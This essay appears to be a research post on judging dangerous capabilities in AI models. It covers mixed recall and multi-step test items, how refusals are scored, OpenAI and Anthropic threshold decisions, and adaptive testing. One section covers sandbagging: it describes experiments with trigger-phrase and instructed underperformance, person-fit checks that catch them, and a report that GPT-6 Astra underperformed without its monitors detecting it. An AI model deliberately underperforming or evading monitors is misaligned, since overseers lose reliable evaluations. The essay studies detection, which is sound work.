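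*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success shows that it can compromise this network without human help, regardless of which steps it recalled and which it worked out. It had enough of each ability the task demanded. The models probably hadn't memorized a published solution, because AISI had built the range over five months and they solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. If the true success rate were below about 78%, 12 successes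 in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

That calculation applies only to this network under these conditions, because all 12 runs used the same network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). No defenders were actively responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show how often the models would succeed without that extra access, or against a security team that detected and responded to them.

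## How should mixed items change a dangerous-capability judgement?

A model can't break into a simulated company if it lacks an ability the attack requires. But most tests of dangerous knowledge consist of separate questions, so a model can make up for weak reasoning with strong recall. If a threat depends on only one of these abilities, the total score can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

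OpenAI and Anthropic partly guard against this by combining several kinds of evidence and acting cautiously when they are unsure. Separate scores for each kind of item would still help, mainly when a developer wants to conclude that a model lacks a capability.

### Two models that both score 70

Imagine a test of hazardous biology with 60 recall items and 40 multi-step items. Model A knows more facts, but Model B is better at multi-step work:

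| Model | Recall items correct | Multi-step items correct | Total with 60 recall and 40 multi-step items | Total with 40 recall and 60 multi-step items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 70 | 60 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70 | 70 |

The developer adds safeguards to any model that scores 65 or more. In this example, the threat depends on multi-step work, and a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 65% of the multi-step items. The original test triggers safeguards for both models, which is a false alarm for Model A. If the mix of items is reversed, the same threshold gives the correct result for both, although neither model has changed.

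The opposite error is false reassurance. A third model that gets 50% of the recall items and 80% of the multi-step items right would score only 62% on the original test, so it would not trigger safeguards despite being the most dangerous of the three. Reversing the mix doesn't remove the problem. If the threat depended on recall, Model A would score too low on the reversed test to trigger safeguards, even though it gets 90% of the recall items right.

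A total score says surprisingly little about multi-step ability. If $S$ is the total on the original test and $m$ is the share of multi-step items the model gets right, then

$$\frac{S-60}{40} \le m \le \frac{S}{40}$$

because the model can get anywhere from none to all of the 60 recall items right. A total of 70 is compatible with any multi-step score from 25% to 100%. Only a total of at least 86 guarantees that the model reached 65% on the multi-step items, and only a total below 26 guarantees that it didn't. Scores on different kinds of item usually rise together, so most models fall well inside these limits, but a safety test also has to catch the exceptions.

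### Showing that a capability is present or absent

A model has a capability if at least one way of using the model brings it out. Showing that a capability is absent is much harder because it means ruling out every way of using the model, so the two claims require different checks.

Model B's 28 correct multi-step answers prove that it can produce those answers, but an evaluator has to rule out memorized answers and clues in the options before concluding that it can do multi-step work. Model A's 24 wrong answers have more possible explanations. It may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, had no room to write out its steps or underperformed on purpose. Even if none of these happened, better prompting or further training might bring the capability out.

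How the evaluator scores refusals can be enough to reverse the judgement. If 12 of Model A's 24 failures were refusals, its multi-step score is 40% when refusals count as wrong, 57% when they are left out and 70% when they count as right. Only the last score is above the danger level of 65%.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches the Critical level if it can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or complete the whole engineering process without people.

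OpenAI used four tests for the High level, each with an "indicative threshold" taken from the performance of human experts:

| Test | Items | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
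| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model exceeds three of the four thresholds if refusals count as successes. OpenAI therefore treats it "precautionarily" as High, though it accepts that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

The tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so the adjustment counted 16 refusals or incomplete answers as successes. If OpenAI had left those items out, as SecureBio did in its tests of the model, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%. To reach the threshold on all 60 items, the model would have to be able to answer 10 of those 16 correctly. Counting every refusal as a success protects against false reassurance, but it also makes a model look more capable when its developer trains it to refuse more. OpenAI attributes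 most of the large jumps in its reported scores to this kind of training.

Requiring a model to exceed several thresholds is better than averaging the tests, because a high score on one can't offset a low score on another. But the outcome depends on which tests the developer includes. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and the test with unpublished protocols because they may have become too easy. Without them, GPT-6 Astra would exceed one of the two remaining thresholds. Each test can also mix recall with inference, so the problem of Models A and B can still occur within a single test.

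For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which models predict the results of biological experiments, such as how mutations change a protein's function. It also ran most of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. No score reached the threshold for its test, and OpenAI concluded that the model isn't Critical in biology.

This argument that the capability is absent is stronger than one based on a low trivia score. OpenAI reasons that the protein task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it is probably worse at design. That inference holds only if anyone capable of the dangerous work would also do well on the test, and working virologists' low scores on the VCT suggest that one can't assume this. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do and calls most of the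 Critical thresholds preliminary.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI came closer to separating recall from reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI suspected that familiarity with old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a version with only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than its predecessor on this version.

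The newer test is better evidence for the Critical level in cybersecurity, which includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws. But a remembered attack could harm someone who hasn't updated their software, so the older test remains relevant to less demanding threats.

OpenAI also acted before it was certain, strengthening its internal controls once it judged that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out such capabilities in its next frontier model, and concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had them.

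### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic relies less on numerical thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy distinguishes significant help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2). In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, and it conservatively treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had.

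Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still kept the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5. In June, it had called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic's evidence included trials with experts and non-experts, automated tests, and an exercise in which five biologists worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on defences against engineered pathogens. Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone through a long process with many bottlenecks, which addresses multi-step work more directly than a total score on short questions does. It used an earlier helpful-only version of the model for the tests most affected by refusals.

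Human judgement is also uncertain. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, supports Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but notes that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts.

The reviewers also question an automated test in which models and people design RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a limit of one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that this gave people two to ten times the model's resources, so a higher token limit might raise the model's score. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

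### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Detailed measurement doesn't always require more questions. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, analysed eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test refusal and truthfulness rather than dangerous knowledge. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for patterns across the 134 models, out of 192, that had complete scores.

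Three factors, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77% of the variation. A single factor accounted for only 47%, and two for 69%. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, so the firmest conclusion is that one safety score isn't enough.

An average can even cancel out what it is supposed to measure. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. When the researchers averaged these two with a third refusal benchmark, 25 well-chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. They then reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores measured strictness. This made the average more coherent, and the correlation rose to 0.96 even though the items were no more informative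 than before.

### Short tests and rare kinds of item

An adaptive test chooses each question in light of the model's earlier answers. It picks the item with the most statistical information about the model's ability $\theta$:

$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2\,P_i(\theta)\,(1-P_i(\theta))$$

Here $a_i$ is the item's discrimination and $P_i$ is the model's chance of success. An item is most informative when the model has a 50% chance of success and success depends strongly on the ability being measured.

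About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank on longer tests, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor. These clearly beat random selection for refusal and truthfulness, but only barely for contextual harm.

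*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive testing to six benchmarks, including the biology questions from WMDP. Using 78 of the 1,273 biology questions, the adaptive test ranked models almost as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.90. However, 78 randomly chosen questions reached 0.86, so most of the reduction was possible because the full set is much longer than a ranking requires.

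A short adaptive test can rank models well without covering every kind of item. Suppose that most questions have a discrimination of 1.5, but a few that require a separate skill have a discrimination of 0.5. If a model has an even chance of answering either kind correctly, each ordinary question provides nine times as much information. The test would therefore choose the ordinary questions first and might never reach the others.

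Random selection can also miss unusual questions. If 20 of the 1,273 WMDP questions were of an unusual kind, a random set of 78 would contain none of them about 28% of the time.

Both teams also discarded items that didn't separate the models, including those that every model failed. Such items are useless for ranking current models, but a new capability could show up first on them.

Neither team checked which kinds of processing its short tests left out, so there is no direct evidence that the tests dropped rare kinds. In related evidence, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the correlation with the full TruthfulQA ranking fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when they spread the same number of items over one pooled test of all eight benchmarks instead of using a separate test of truthfulness. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods selects items evenly across difficulty levels, but recall and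 multi-step items can be equally difficult. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. Designers of a dangerous-capability test could set aside a number of questions for each kind of item and use adaptive selection only within each kind.

### Models that fail easy items and pass hard ones

A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, to avoid restrictions. Item response theory can help detect this, because a model that really lacks ability should fail mostly on the hard items.

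Suppose a model has a 95% chance on an easy item and a 20% chance on a hard one. The probability that it passes the easy item and fails the hard one is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is very suspicious. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to the whole test:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell - \mathrm{E}[\ell]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}, \qquad \ell = \sum_i \big[x_i \log P_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-P_i)\big]$$

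where $x_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is unlikely for a model of that ability.

To test the check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every HarmBench item, some only for their weakest category, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It caught only 35% of the runs that gave the instruction for every item, because a model that changes all its answers in the same direction looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

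Comparing a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these uniform cases. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each type. But when a developer has to decide whether to release a newly trained model, there is no earlier estimate to compare against.

The models in this experiment were also following an instruction, and the researchers warn that a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. The experiment included only about 30 runs of each type, and none involved a model hiding dangerous knowledge. Such checks are still needed. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it found that the model could underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it.

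An unusual pattern can also have an innocent explanation. Model A might fail multi-step items that most models get right, yet correctly answer recall items that most models get wrong. A model whose developer had filtered biology out of its training text might show a similar pattern on a broad science test. If 5 of 100 models were sandbagging selectively, a check that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag about 14 models, of which only 4 or 5 would be sandbagging. A flag is a good reason to read a model's answers, but not enough to conclude that it is sandbagging.

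### Separate scores, item records and scoring conditions

The most direct remedy for the problem of Models A and B is to publish separate recall and multi-step scores. These show the 30-point gap in multi-step ability, which cannot be seen in the total of 70.

Scoring multi-step items separately makes each score less precise, because it rests on fewer items. With 40 multi-step items, the 95% interval runs from roughly 25% to 55% for Model A, which scored 40%, and from about 56% to 84% for Model B, which scored 70%. Model B's true score could therefore still be below the 65% danger level. Narrowing Model A's interval to five points either way would take about 370 multi-step items, and expert-written questions are expensive.

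Someone also has to sort the items into groups and check the labels, for instance by comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning. The labels need updating as models learn to do more without writing out their steps. In tests included in OpenAI's system card, AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written reasoning, half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent time for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the 31-minute figure.

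If evaluators release results for every item, others can test their own groupings. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, to show that such releases are practical. According to the paper, developers have already paid to generate the responses, so most of the extra work is converting and checking the files.

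If a definition changes, item records would also let an evaluator regroup earlier answers to fit the new one instead of running the whole test again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's policy.

The main objection to releasing items is that they could end up in training data. OpenEval argues that developers can filter out known items more easily than secret ones, and that evaluators could delay publication or restrict access to verified users. This is fairly convincing for ordinary benchmarks. For questions about weapons, a safer compromise would be to publish each item's type and result but show the questions only to vetted auditors.

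The easiest remedy is to state the scoring conditions. A developer can report in a few lines whether the model could write out its reasoning, which tools and token limit it had, whether its safeguards were on and how the evaluator counted refusals. OpenEval stores the exact prompt and settings with each response for this purpose. Without the conditions, a score can mislead. On the tacit-knowledge test, readers who saw only the 63% score and readers who saw only the 90% score would reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra had passed the threshold.

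### Is a cautious threshold enough?

A developer could reply that it doesn't need to tell Model A from Model B if it gives both the same safeguards. Anthropic takes roughly this approach, and may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. Caution also has fewer drawbacks when trusted users can work with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that everyone can use with strong safeguards, while approved organizations can apply for access to the less restricted version.

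This objection is persuasive for the most severe threats. If a catastrophe would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A model able to solve 65% of the multi-step items would get 16 or fewer out of 40 right only about once in a thousand tests, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for Model A's score. But to go without the safeguards, the developer would also have to be at least 99% sure that refusals, poor prompting or sandbagging hadn't lowered the score, and a separate multi-step score can't provide that assurance by itself.

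However, setting a cautious threshold doesn't solve the problem with a mixed total. The developer in the example would have to set the threshold at 26 to be certain of catching every model that gets 65% of the multi-step items right. If all the items had four options, random guessing would score 25 on average, so almost any model that knew some biology would trigger safeguards.

False alarms also burden legitimate users. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology. More detailed scores could help a developer decide which topics to keep blocking, even when the scores don't justify removing all safeguards.

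*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a series of warning levels between the main thresholds, so that outsiders can follow decisions like Anthropic's choice to add safeguards to a model it judged to be below CB-2. This would help, but levels based on the same mixed total would still group Models A and B together. Distinguishing them matters more as models pass the lower thresholds, because the remaining decisions increasingly depend on showing that a model can't yet do the most demanding work.
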